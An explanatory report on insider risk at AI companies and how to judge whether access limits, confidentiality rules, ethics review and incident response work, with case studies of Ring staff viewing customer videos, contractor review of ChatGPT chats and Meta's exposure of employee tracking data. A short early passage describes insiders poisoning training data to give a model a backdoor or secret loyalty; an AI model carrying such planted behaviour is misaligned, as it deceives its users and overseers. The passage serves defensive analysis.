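# Insider risk in AI companies and how to tell whether internal controls reduce it

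## What internal controls should prevent, and what would show that they work

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises causes harm through that access, on purpose or by mistake. Security specialists have worked on it for decades, but companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a particular form of it. Some of their staff can read what users type into a chatbot, and others can alter the data and code used to train the next model. These companies try to reduce the risk with four internal controls: limits on access, confidentiality rules, internal ethics review and incident response. Checking whether a company has written these controls down is fairly easy, but finding out whether they reduce harm is much harder.

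### Who counts as an insider

According to *Categories of Insider Threats*, a paper from INSA, a US intelligence and security association, organisations make up their own categories of insider threat, so their terms are similar but do not match.

In May 2023 NPSA, the British authority that advises organisations on personnel security, broadened its definition of an insider. The term had meant a person who exploited, or meant to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now means anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. NPSA explained that people who mean no harm also cause losses, and that most definitions in the research literature are based on access and leave malice out. It kept a separate term, "insider threat", for people who intend harm or are likely to cause it.

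*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives almost the same definition of an insider as NPSA. But NPSA uses "insider threat" to mean a person or group, while CISA uses it to mean the potential for harm.

NPSA's wider definition of an insider is useful for judging controls, because an access limit applies to every engineer, including the great majority who will never misuse anything, and nobody knows beforehand who will. The definition also covers contractors and interns. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) keep the narrower definition, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They point out that NPSA's new wording makes everyone an insider.

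Both agencies define insider harm as harm to the organisation, which fits AI companies poorly. When an employee reads a stranger's conversations out of curiosity, the stranger is harmed first, and the company may lose nothing unless the incident becomes public.

A malicious insider does something they know is illicit, for reasons such as money or a grievance. A careless insider ignores a policy or makes a mistake; CISA's examples include putting off security updates and sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address. A manipulated insider acts because an outsider has tricked, recruited or coerced them.

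Manipulated insiders don't fit well into the usual categories. CISA classifies an employee who opens an infected attachment as an accidental threat and one who colludes with criminals as a malicious threat. Martin and Mercer avoid this problem by treating intention and outside influence as separate variables. A blackmailed engineer who knowingly copies files is high on both, while the victim of a fake email is high only on outside influence. They think insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service, could do the most harm.

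Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) gives a rough idea of what causes insider incidents. Its researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations and analysed 7,490 incidents. Careless staff caused 53% of them and malicious insiders 27%. The remaining 20% involved stolen credentials, a group that Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* describes as "outsmarted" employees. A security vendor, DTEX, sponsored the study, and every organisation in it had already suffered at least one material insider event. The most serious limit is that the figures cover only the incidents that the organisations discovered.

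### The harms

The first of the two main harms is unauthorised use of user data. An AI service holds account records, stored conversations, logs and training sets, and some staff need to open them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells users of its consumer products that employees cannot read their conversations by default. It makes exceptions for conversations that users agree to share with their feedback and for reviews by designated safety staff who enforce the usage policy. A company that polices abuse of its product therefore cannot close off access altogether. Misuse is then hard to spot, because an improper lookup and a proper one can involve the same person, tool and kind of record, and differ only in purpose.

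The second thing controls should prevent is tampering with training. A model learns its behaviour from data, so an insider can change it by adding poisoned data (training data altered to make the model misbehave) without touching the product's visible code. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders already have the access they need, whereas outsiders must first break in. *AI Integrity* (2026) divides the possible results into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, efficient or reliable, and subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour such as a backdoor or a secret loyalty. It rates insider threats as moderately likely. It says executives may be tempted to subvert a very powerful model, while junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the data, the training pipeline and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),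 and fewer people watch what they do.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that someone who tampers with the data, tests or code used to train later models could do damage that compounds from one model generation to the next and is hard to detect.

Internal controls should also prevent theft of secrets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025.

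### Four controls and when each one acts

Access limits act before misuse by removing the opportunity. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access the job requires. In practice, access tends to grow through what Martin and Mercer call "privilege creep", in which employees change roles and nobody cancels their old permissions. They add that a determined insider can often find a way around the limits. Another access limit, two-person approval, requires a second person's consent to any sensitive change. It stops a lone insider at the moment of the attempt and also catches some honest mistakes.

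Confidentiality rules in contracts and staff policies tell people what is off limits and threaten consequences before a breach, and give the company grounds to discipline or sue afterwards. They do nothing to stop a breach in progress, and they have little effect on an employee who does not realise that an outsider is directing events.

Internal ethics review acts earliest of the four controls, because a committee examines a project and can refuse it before work starts. It is the only one aimed at harm that the organisation itself might otherwise approve, such as a plan to train on data that users never expected to share. It does not stop an insider who never submits anything to the committee.

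Incident response begins after misuse. The company contains the damage, finds out who was harmed and repairs what it can. The organisations that the Ponemon Institute studied took 67 days on average to contain an incident, and contained only 13% in under 30 days.

Apart from approval rules, only monitoring works while misuse is going on, and it depends on an access log, a record of who opened, copied or changed what, and when. People or software checking the log as it grows can interrupt misuse, but a log that nobody reads until a complaint arrives helps only with the investigation. The home-camera company Ring had rules against misuse but no monitoring, so it could neither interrupt misuse nor readily investigate it. In mid-2026, when Anthropic was retaining conversations with its most capable class of models for 30 days, it promised to record every staff access to those conversations in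 a tamper-proof log that reviewers could not suppress. It withdrew the retention requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Such a log would greatly help investigators, but Anthropic did not specify who would read it or how often.

### Design, operation and effect

A claim that a control "works" can mean three different things. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks assessors to determine whether controls are correctly in place, whether they operate as intended and whether they produce the desired outcome. Evidence of design shows that a control exists on paper and would do its job if people followed it. Evidence of operation shows that it runs in practice. Evidence of effect shows that misuse falls because of it. For the four controls,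 each kind would look roughly like this:

| Control | Design | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | A policy listing which roles may open user data | Head counts at each access level; log entries that match assigned work | Fewer improper lookups among staff under the limit than among similar staff outside it |
| Confidentiality rules | A signed agreement | Training records; a history of enforcement | Fewer leaks, with the same effort spent on finding them |
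| Ethics review | A committee with written powers | Minutes; projects that the committee refused or changed | Fewer harmful projects than at similar organisations without review |
| Incident response | A written plan | Timed drills; timelines of real incidents | Shorter exposure and fewer people affected |

Financial auditors have long experience with the first two columns. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal controls at US listed companies, requires auditors to test design and operation separately. It ranks the ways of testing from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The standard also bases the severity of a weakness on what the control could let through, even if nothing has got through yet. By that measure, an AI company with no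 known incident can still have a serious weakness.

Most of what AI companies publish about insiders is evidence of how controls are designed. In a typical statement, Anthropic says it bases employees' access on least privilege. That is sensible, but the statement doesn't include how many people have access or how often anyone checks. Evidence of how controls operate does exist, but access to it is usually restricted. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists an outside auditor's SOC 2 Type 2 report on the company's security, confidentiality and privacy controls from July 2025 to June 2026, but only logged-in users can read it.

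Companies have some good reasons for disclosing so little. Delaney and colleagues would have developers give regulators a confidential annex covering head counts at each access level, logging practices, approval rules for sensitive operations and past breaches, because a public account of the defences could help a malicious insider evade them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many security details are legitimately confidential. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", since public information rarely reveals, for example, whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

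Evidence that a control has an effect is scarce for a different reason, because it requires comparing similar staff with and without the control, as *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* did with hospital workers. Few organisations attempt this. Martin and Mercer, who work in the field, concede that many established practices in personnel security have only limited empirical support.

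### Why incident counts mislead

The obvious shortcut is to count incidents and see whether the number falls. It fails because nobody counts incidents directly. A company counts the ones it notices:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected

Suppose a company's staff misuse user data 40 times in a year. The company has almost no monitoring and detects 10% of the cases, so it records 4. The next year it tightens access and starts checking its logs. Misuse drops to 10 cases, and the company detects 60% of them, so it records 6. Recorded cases have risen by half even though misuse has fallen by three quarters, and a journalist with the two recorded totals would reasonably report that the problem was getting worse.

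Weaker monitoring can also make misuse appear to fall. If the company had instead cut its monitoring and detected only 2.5% of 80 cases, it would have recorded 2 and could have announced that incidents had halved in a year when misuse doubled. Two companies with the same number of recorded incidents may also have very different amounts of misuse.

The 4 and the 6 are averages, and the actual totals vary by chance. If each case is equally and independently likely to be detected, the improved company would record no more incidents in the second year than in the first about one time in four. With totals this small, one or two years of data is weak evidence in either direction.

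In hospitals, too, recorded infection rates can rise when staff look harder for infections. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits had higher recorded rates. *Beyond the Reported Numbers* found that the recorded mix of infections varied widely between hospitals in south-east Romania. It attributes the differences mainly to diagnosis and reporting, and doubts that they reflect true rates. According to the surgical review, the distortion from better case finding fades with time, and two of the studies it covers found that the benefit of surveillance was clearest after about five years. An AI company that has just installed monitoring should likewise expect its recorded incidents to rise at first.

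Detection also differs between kinds of insider, because malicious insiders hide what they do. Martin and Mercer conclude that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence as evidence that none occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that organisations discover 60% of careless incidents and 20% of malicious ones. The Ponemon Institute's 53 careless and 27 malicious incidents per 100 recorded would then represent about 88 and 135 real ones, and malice would be the more common cause. Nobody knows the true shares, so the recorded 53% is weak support for putting most of a security budget into preventing carelessness.

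A count of detected incidents becomes informative once the share of incidents detected is roughly known. Companies can estimate that share with staged misuse tests, which are authorised, harmless imitations of misuse that show how often the controls detect it. Without such an estimate, a single incident can be more informative than a yearly total if it is described fully enough to answer five questions.

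1. Who had access? If three people could have opened the data, the company had a limit that one of them abused. If thousands could, it hardly had a limit.
2. What did the rule forbid? Sometimes the act broke a clear rule, and sometimes no rule covered it, which points to a fault of design.
3. How did the company find the misuse, and how soon? Discovery by its own monitoring is evidence that a control operated. Discovery through a victim, a colleague's chance remark or a newspaper is evidence that it did not.
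4. Could the company reconstruct the scope, that is, establish whose data the insider touched and what the insider changed? Without logs it can only guess, and it cannot tell users whether they were among those affected.
5. What showed that the remedy worked? After an incident companies usually announce a dismissal, a new policy or a new tool. Each of these is evidence of design again, until someone tests it or compares misuse before and after with the same effort at detection.

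## Ring staff who watched customers' private videos

Very few cases of insider misuse have left a public record detailed enough to answer those five questions. One involves Ring, a California company that sells internet-connected doorbells and home cameras. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Ring over how its staff had handled customers' recordings. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) gives the dates of each change in staff access and of the misuse that followed. Ring tightened access three times in 17 months, and people kept finding new cases of misuse.

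These are all allegations that no court tested, because Ring settled without admitting or denying them. CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges* reports that Amazon, which bought Ring in February 2018, disagreed with the allegations, denied breaking the law and said Ring had fixed the problems itself years before the inquiry.

### Why so many people could watch

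Ring has sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016, and customers have put them in bedrooms, nurseries and bathrooms. The FTC alleges that until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 nothing stopped staff from downloading and sharing them. A customer service agent who needed one customer's video could also open those of thousands of other customers. An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch footage from inside bedrooms.

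Some of these people did need access to some videos, because Ring used customers' recordings to train algorithms and had staff and contractors label the people and objects in them, a routine part of building AI. The FTC objected that customers had not knowingly agreed to this. Before December 2017, Ring's terms mentioned only a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", in the middle of a long legal text. Ring then described the practice in its privacy policy and had customers tick a box to accept the whole document. By the FTC's account, Ring did not start limiting research to videos that people had posted publicly and recordings from staff, contractors, and their friends and family who had agreed in writing until January 2018.

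Ring's employee handbook and an agreement that employees signed both prohibited misuse of data. But Ring gave no training on privacy or data security before May 2018, and never told staff that customers' videos were sensitive. An assessor who looked only at documents would have found a confidentiality control in place throughout the worst of the misuse.

### Each new limit and the misuse that followed

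Between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 female customers and colleagues. The FTC alleges that he looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Spy Cam", and did this hundreds of times, often for an hour or more a day. If Ring restricted downloads in July 2017, as the FTC's dates imply, the restriction did not stop him from watching recordings.

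A female colleague, not Ring's systems, noticed what he was doing. She told her supervisor, who at first dismissed the report and said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not pass the report on until noticing that the man was watching only "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

The supervisor's first reaction followed from how Ring had set up access. Engineers could browse customers' videos freely, so heavy browsing looked like work. If Ring had required each viewing to match a support request or an engineering task, the same behaviour would have stood out within days.

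In September 2017 Ring responded with its first limit on who could open videos, requiring customer service agents to get the customer's consent. Hundreds of other employees and the contractors in Ukraine kept their access to all videos. In January 2018 another male employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her stored recordings without permission.

The second limit came in February 2018. Engineers, including the contractors, could now open customers' videos only if they had a business need. The FTC links the timing partly to Ring's wish to look more appealing to potential buyers. It then lists three more cases:

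- In February 2018 a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised pathway into Ring's services to try to reach customers' videos. Ring learned of it because an employee happened to report it, and then removed the Ukrainian team's ability to create such pathways.
- In May 2018 an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings without consent.
- Between March 2018 and September 2019 an employee gave Ring devices to numerous people and watched their videos without their knowledge. A whistleblower told Ring in August 2020, 11 months after the man had left, and alleged that he had taken copies with him.

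Ring's third limit, in February 2019, required the customer's consent before most employees or contractors could open a private video. The man who gave away devices kept accessing videos for another seven months. The FTC does not explain how he did so. If he had set up the devices himself and kept the passwords, a limit on staff tools would not have stopped him.

### Almost a before-and-after test

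Ring changed one type of control several times, on known dates, while its product stayed much the same. It also changed the rules for some groups before others. From September 2017 until February 2018, customer service agents worked under a limit and engineers did not, so the engineers could serve as a comparison group.

With full records of who opened what, Ring could have used that gap. Each month an investigator could have drawn a random sample of viewings from both groups and checked whether each one matched a task. The effect of the limit would then be the change among agents minus the change among engineers:

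effect = (agents after − agents before) − (engineers after − engineers before)

Suppose, for illustration, that improper viewings per 100 staff per month had fallen from 8 to 2 among agents and from 10 to 9 among engineers. Subtracting the engineers' drop of 1 from the agents' drop of 6 gives the limit's estimated effect, which is 5 fewer improper viewings per 100 agents per month. The subtraction matters because Ring had just fired someone for spying, which probably frightened both groups. The estimate would still depend on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the limit.

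Ring apparently could not do any of this. The FTC alleges that Ring had no basic measures to monitor and detect improper access before February 2019 and therefore "has no idea" how many cases occurred. Only the cases that came to light can be listed, and the table below shows why it is misleading to treat that list as a measurement. The table starts in January 2016 because the FTC dates Ring's poor practices from at least 2016, and it ends in January 2020, the last month that the FTC's charges about those practices cover.

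| Period | Who could open private videos | Known cases that began | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to August 2017 | All employees and the contractors in Ukraine | 1 | 0.6 |
| September 2017 to January 2018 | Customer service agents with consent; others freely | 1 | 2.4 |
| February 2018 to January 2019 | Agents with consent; engineers with a business need | 3 | 3.0 |
| February 2019 to January 2020 | Most staff only with consent | 0, though one earlier case continued | 0 |

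It is not believable that the first two limits made misuse five times as common and the third ended it, as these figures suggest. The count depended on whether a colleague happened to see misuse and chose to report it. Staff may well have become more willing to report it after the 2017 firing, and again after training began in May 2018. The FTC may also have left out some cases it knew about.

Even with good records, the comparison would have been hard to interpret. In February 2018, the month Amazon bought the company, Ring both restricted engineers' access and narrowed the pool of videos for research, so the effects of these changes would have been hard to separate. Ring also tended to act just after somebody had exposed a case, and an ordinary period often follows a bad one whatever anyone does.

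The FTC's dates are not quite consistent either. It writes in one passage that Ring lacked monitoring before February 2019, but its closing list of failures gives the date as January 2018. If the earlier date is right, Ring had some monitoring when the contractor built his pathway, and it did not detect him. The closing list also puts the end of engineers' unrestricted access in January 2018 rather than February, so it is unclear whether the employee who spied on his colleague that January did so before or after the change.

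The kinds of misuse changed in a way that the totals don't show. The two earliest cases required only the access that Ring had given everyone. In the later ones, a contractor tried to get around the limits, an employee passed on information about a single customer, and another watched people he had given cameras to. This fits the idea that access limits stopped the easiest kind of spying and left the kinds they are bad at stopping. But five cases found by luck are weak evidence, and the same pattern could have arisen because colleagues grew more alert to unusual behaviour.

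Ring also could not establish the scope of the misuse. It could reconstruct at least part of what the 2017 employee had done, which suggests that some record of his viewing survived, but it looked only after a colleague had named him. The FTC has totals for outside attacks on Ring but not for misuse by staff. Outsiders with stolen or guessed passwords compromised the accounts of about 55,000 US customers, and in at least 910 of those accounts they went further, for example by watching stored or live video.

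### What the court order requires

A federal judge approved the settlement on 16 June 2023. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to pay $5.8 million, which the agency said it would use for refunds, and to run a privacy and security programme for 20 years.

The order lets Ring's staff and contractors view private recordings only with the user's express consent or to meet a legal requirement, investigate suspected illegal activity, pursue Ring's own legal claims or defence, or prevent harm or financial loss. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Every reviewer must be trained and attest that they will view recordings only for the purpose Ring has specified. Ring must also limit each person's access to what their job requires and check at least once a year that they still need it.

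To catch people who break these rules, Ring must log and monitor staff access, including every time somebody opens a recording. This requirement would do more than the order's other terms to make a future before-and-after comparison possible. Ring must also test its safeguards at least once a year and hire specialists to try to break through its access controls. Those specialists will mostly find out whether someone without permission can get in, and may not find out whether anyone notices when a person with permission opens the wrong video, which was the problem in 2017. A staged misuse test would show that, but the order does not specifically require one.

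An independent assessor must examine the programme after the first year and then every two years. The FTC can reject the assessor that Ring proposes. The assessor must list the evidence, report the hours that each team member worked, and avoid relying mainly on what Ring's managers assert. Financial auditing has a similar rule that asking staff is never enough. Ring's chief executive must also certify each year that the company has carried out the order and knows of no undisclosed serious breach. An executive whose monitoring systems detect nothing can sign that certificate in good faith even if breaches have occurred.

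Ring must report an incident to the FTC if it discovers unauthorised access to the recordings of 10 or more accounts, or if another law obliges it to notify a government body. The 2017 spying, with at least 81 victims, would clearly qualify, and the man who gave devices to "numerous" people would probably qualify. The employee who watched one colleague and the one who informed the ex-husband would not, unless another law required notice. The contractor's case would count only if Ring believed that he had actually reached enough recordings. The threshold therefore misses one person spying on someone they know, which may be the most dangerous kind of case for the victim, and Ring's reports to the FTC could fall to zero while such cases continued.

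### Deleting the models

The settlement also gave Ring 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research. Ring had 90 days to delete the numerical representations of people's faces collected before that date, along with any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from reviewing and annotating those recordings.

The deletion requirement is meant to stop a company from keeping what it gained by misusing data. If Ring had to delete only the videos, it could have kept software already trained on them, and other companies would have little reason to ask customers first. The requirement also affects insider risk indirectly, because a company that expects to lose any model trained on recordings without consent has less reason to let hundreds of people open them for labelling.

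The deletion order has limits as a remedy. Ring itself has to work out which models came from the annotated videos, and the order covers only models that Ring has identified or reasonably could identify. A company with poor records of what went into each model would have less to delete. Ring could also keep a model if deletion was "technically infeasible" and its chief executive explained why in a sworn statement. The order came more than five years after the cut-off date, by which time Ring may have replaced many of its 2017 models anyway. Deleting models also does nothing for the 81 women, because no model was trained by spying on them. Any private copies of customers' videos would be outside Ring's control.

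### What outsiders can check since 2023

Under the order's deadlines, the following evidence should now exist. Ring should have sworn by mid-September 2023 that it had deleted the recordings and models. The first independent assessment was due in August 2024, and the second, covering the two years to June 2026, was due in August 2026. The chief executive should have signed three yearly certificates.

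Ring must send the FTC the certificates, the incident reports and the first assessment, but it keeps the later assessments on file unless the agency asks for them. The order does not require Ring or the FTC to publish any of these documents. An outsider who wants to know whether spying has fallen would need the assessors' findings and several years of log reviews, carried out with the same effort each year. The court order is fairly strong evidence of how Ring's controls are designed, because a breach can have legal consequences, but it is not evidence that staff have stopped watching people.

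The order required Ring to email a notice to everyone who had an account before February 2018. According to the notice, the FTC alleges that "a limited number of employees" viewed videos without permission. The FTC's complaint is harsher, calling it "highly likely" that numerous other incidents went undetected. The notice also states that "only a very small number of employees" can now open customers' videos, but it gives no figure. Its standard text does not tell individual customers whether anyone watched their videos, and for most customers Ring could not have known.

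### The same question for chatbots

Conversations with AI chatbots can be as private as a bedroom video, and AI companies, like Ring, pay people to look at them. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarise what the user wanted and score several versions of the reply from one to seven. One aim is to make ChatGPT flatter users less.

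Two days after Cox's article, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A judge must still decide whether the two may sue on behalf of other users. News coverage up to mid-October 2026 showed no further step in the case.

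As Konnath describes it, the complaint is about the review programme itself, not a reviewer who broke its rules. That makes it closer to the FTC's charge that Ring let staff and contractors view private recordings without customers' knowledge or consent than to the case of the man who watched 81 women. But Ring shows that the two problems are connected, because a few of the people given access to label data or rate replies may use it for something else.

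OpenAI's reported reply covered the programme but not the lawsuit. The company told 404 Media, which published Cox's article, that software called Privacy Filter removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers before reviewers see a conversation. Reviewers do not see usernames. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss uncommon identifying details, particularly in short conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person lives. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a help page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance".

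Consent is likely to matter in any such case. In August 2026, OpenAI argued in a different privacy suit that the plaintiff had consented by accepting its terms of use and privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The Ring order rules out that kind of consent, but it binds only Ring, and a court hearing a claim against OpenAI may apply a different standard. Constantin points to a stricter rule in Europe, where the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that a company must tell people about a transfer of their data before it happens, even if the recipient cannot identify them. Constantin, a journalist, reads the judgment to mean that OpenAI owed users that information when it collected their conversations, but the court was not ruling on OpenAI.

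Companies also differ in their default settings. By default, OpenAI can use conversations from ordinary consumer accounts to improve its models. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review chats for this purpose only if the user has opted in, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats. Turning the setting off does not rule out all human review. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that OpenAI may still review temporary chats for abuse, although it does not use them for training.

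OpenAI could measure whether its controls reduce harm. It could have trained checkers look for identifying details in a random sample of filtered conversations, then publish the share that still contain them. That would be evidence that the filter operates, and repeating the check after each update would show whether it was improving. But a filter only reduces the harm a reviewer could do with each conversation. To learn whether reviewers copy conversations, search for people they know or pass on what they read, OpenAI would need to record each viewing and have someone check the records, as the order requires of Ring.

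A remedy like Ring's would be much harder to carry out for a chatbot. Switching off the setting does not affect conversations that OpenAI has already collected, and a deleted chat may survive in an anonymised dataset, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. If a court ordered OpenAI to delete every model developed "in whole or in part" from improperly reviewed chats, the order could cover a general-purpose model used by hundreds of millions of people, even if those chats were a tiny part of its training data. OpenAI would have a strong incentive to argue that deletion was infeasible, and the court could judge that argument only if the company had records of which conversations were used to train each model.

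## Meta's exposure of employee records gathered for AI training

Companies can also mishandle their own employees' private records without anybody spying. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would record how they used their work computers and train AI models on the recordings. In June it found that people throughout the company could access some of this material. Meta did not suspect foul play. Since nobody was trying to evade the controls, they should have prevented this more easily than the spying at Ring.

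### What Meta recorded and what it promised

The Model Capability Initiative (MCI) logged keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, and took periodic screenshots. Meta wanted examples for training AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, because its models still handled dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts poorly. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, the software covered both permanent and contingent staff and ran on an approved list of apps and websites such as Gmail and Google Chat. When an employee asked how to opt out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that nobody could on a work laptop.

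Meta promised to use the recordings only to train AI, never to judge performance, and to protect sensitive content. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* adds that the tool would capture what was on the screen but would not read files or attachments. In May, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg assured staff that "no human is looking at or watching" what they did on their computers (World Ecology, 2026). That promise was hard to keep because researchers usually have to handle training data to prepare it.

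MCI collected more than staff had first understood. Paul and Sterling, reporting for Reuters in late May, found that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites and captured emails and direct messages that colleagues outside the US sent to American staff. One employee analysed MCI's log files and concluded that it was also storing web addresses, code changes and copied text without encryption. Others repeated the analysis and got the same result. A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss them, and the employee's post disappeared. The dispute over encryption remains unresolved and is separate from the fault that Meta found in June.

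By May more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme, according to Straight Arrow. In *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, they warned of "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure" and said the tool would inevitably collect social security numbers and health information. The breach warning came true within weeks, but the same warning would apply to almost any large store of private data. The signatories also made a more specific complaint. Meta requires a "people data review" before anyone processes employee data, and they wrote that staff who asked about these reviews did not receive a completed one. That does not prove that Meta skipped the review, though Meta could have settled the question by showing a completed one.

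Meta partly scaled back its employee tracking at the start of June. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) describes a memo that promised stronger privacy protections, let some staff request exemptions and let everyone pause the tracker for 30 minutes. The pauses and exemptions reduced what Meta would collect from then on, but did not limit who could open the records it already had.

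### How the data got out, and for how long

On Thursday 18 June, Meta discovered that unauthorized staff could access MCI data. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president overseeing AI research, later said that the company had addressed the problem within four hours. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this first fix failed. On Monday 22 June, an engineer warned in an internal security notice that the databases were still open to all workers, according to Outlook Business. Meta paused MCI the same day.

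According to an internal document, the material included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data". Malwarebytes' *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review* (2026) describes it as spread across thousands of internal tables. Quartz (2026) also lists tax and medical records, based on one employee's account. However, in the comment Ticong quotes, the employee claims only to have opened such records on a work computer, and nobody has confirmed that they were in the exposed tables. Meta rated the incident SEV 2, the third-highest level on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 5.

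The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that Bosworth, in an interview filmed in late June, said the data had been "quite secure", with only a handful of people able to reach it. He said a researcher working with it then put a transformed version in the wrong place. If that is right, Meta had limited access to a storage location, and the data lost its protection when it moved. Access limits often fail this way because a copy usually takes on the permissions of the place where it is stored.

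The exposed records also included "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)", which Meta has not publicly explained. They appear to rate how sensitive each item is. If so, software could have compared each table's rating with the number of people able to open it and raised an alarm soon after the researcher moved the data.

Nobody outside Meta knows how long the exposure lasted. Kasriel's four-hour figure covers only the time from the discovery to a fix that failed. If the tables stayed open until the engineer's notice, the exposure lasted at least four days. It could have lasted two months or more, because Meta had started MCI inside its AI unit before announcing it in April. Meta must know, or be able to find out, when the researcher moved the data, but it has published only the four-hour figure.

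### What "no indication" of improper access is worth

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the company had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data. Meta could have said this either because nobody misused the data or because somebody did and the company had no way of noticing.

How much the statement should reassure anyone depends on how likely Meta's checks were to find misuse. Let *p* be the chance, before any check, that somebody misused the data, and *d* the chance that the checks would have found it. If the checks find nothing, and never raise false alarms, then:

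remaining chance of misuse = *p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

The table takes *p* as 30%, purely for illustration.

| Chance that the checks would find misuse | Chance of misuse after they find none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

If checks are poor, finding "no indication" of misuse barely changes the estimated chance that it happened. A starting estimate of 30% is not especially pessimistic. Meta had about 78,000 employees in May, and if each independently had just a one-in-220,000 chance of finding and misusing the data, the chance that at least one did so would be 30%. However, most staff probably did not know the tables existed until the notice went out, which is a reason to start lower.

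The wording also leaves gaps. Clayton mentioned employees, but contingent workers may also have had access. "Improperly" is ambiguous when everyone has access, because someone who opened an unrestricted table and read a colleague's messages may not have broken a clear rule. Bosworth's statement that there was "no breach" seems to mean only that no outsider got in.

For "no indication" to count as evidence of absence, Meta would need access logs with these properties:

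1. They record every reading of the tables. Databases often log changes to data but not readings unless somebody turns that on.
2. They start on the day the researcher moved the data. Logs that begin on 18 June would miss the period when nobody at Meta knew about the problem.
3. They cover copies, including downloads, saved search results and any further tables that people built from the exposed ones.
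4. They identify the person behind each reading. An AI assistant or automated job may read data through its own account, which can hide the employee who set it to work.

Somebody must then identify the people in the logs who had no assigned work on MCI and ask each of them why they opened the data. Meta could also test whether the logs are complete. The staff who found and reported the exposure probably opened some of the tables, and if their visits are missing from the logs, other people's may be missing too. Even complete logs would not show whether anyone had photographed a screen. After these checks, Meta could publish how many people outside the project had opened the tables and what it learned from them.

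Meta may well have some of these records. Entrepreneur reports that it has monitored activity on company machines for years, whereas Ring had almost no records to consult. But Clayton's statement gave no numbers and didn't describe the search, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table applies. MCI's screenshots might have shown people opening the tables, but using the screenshots to investigate staff would have broken the promise to use them only for training.

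Meta would also struggle to tell individual employees whether their records were exposed. Paul and Sterling report that Meta had "dissociated" MCI data from details identifying employees, and told staff that it therefore could not look up or delete one person's records. The separation was meant to protect privacy, but it gives weak protection against colleagues, who may recognise the people in a private conversation from what they wrote. It also makes the scope of the exposure harder to work out. The safest course would be to notify everyone who had run the tool, and colleagues abroad whose messages it might have captured.

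### The wrong advice in March

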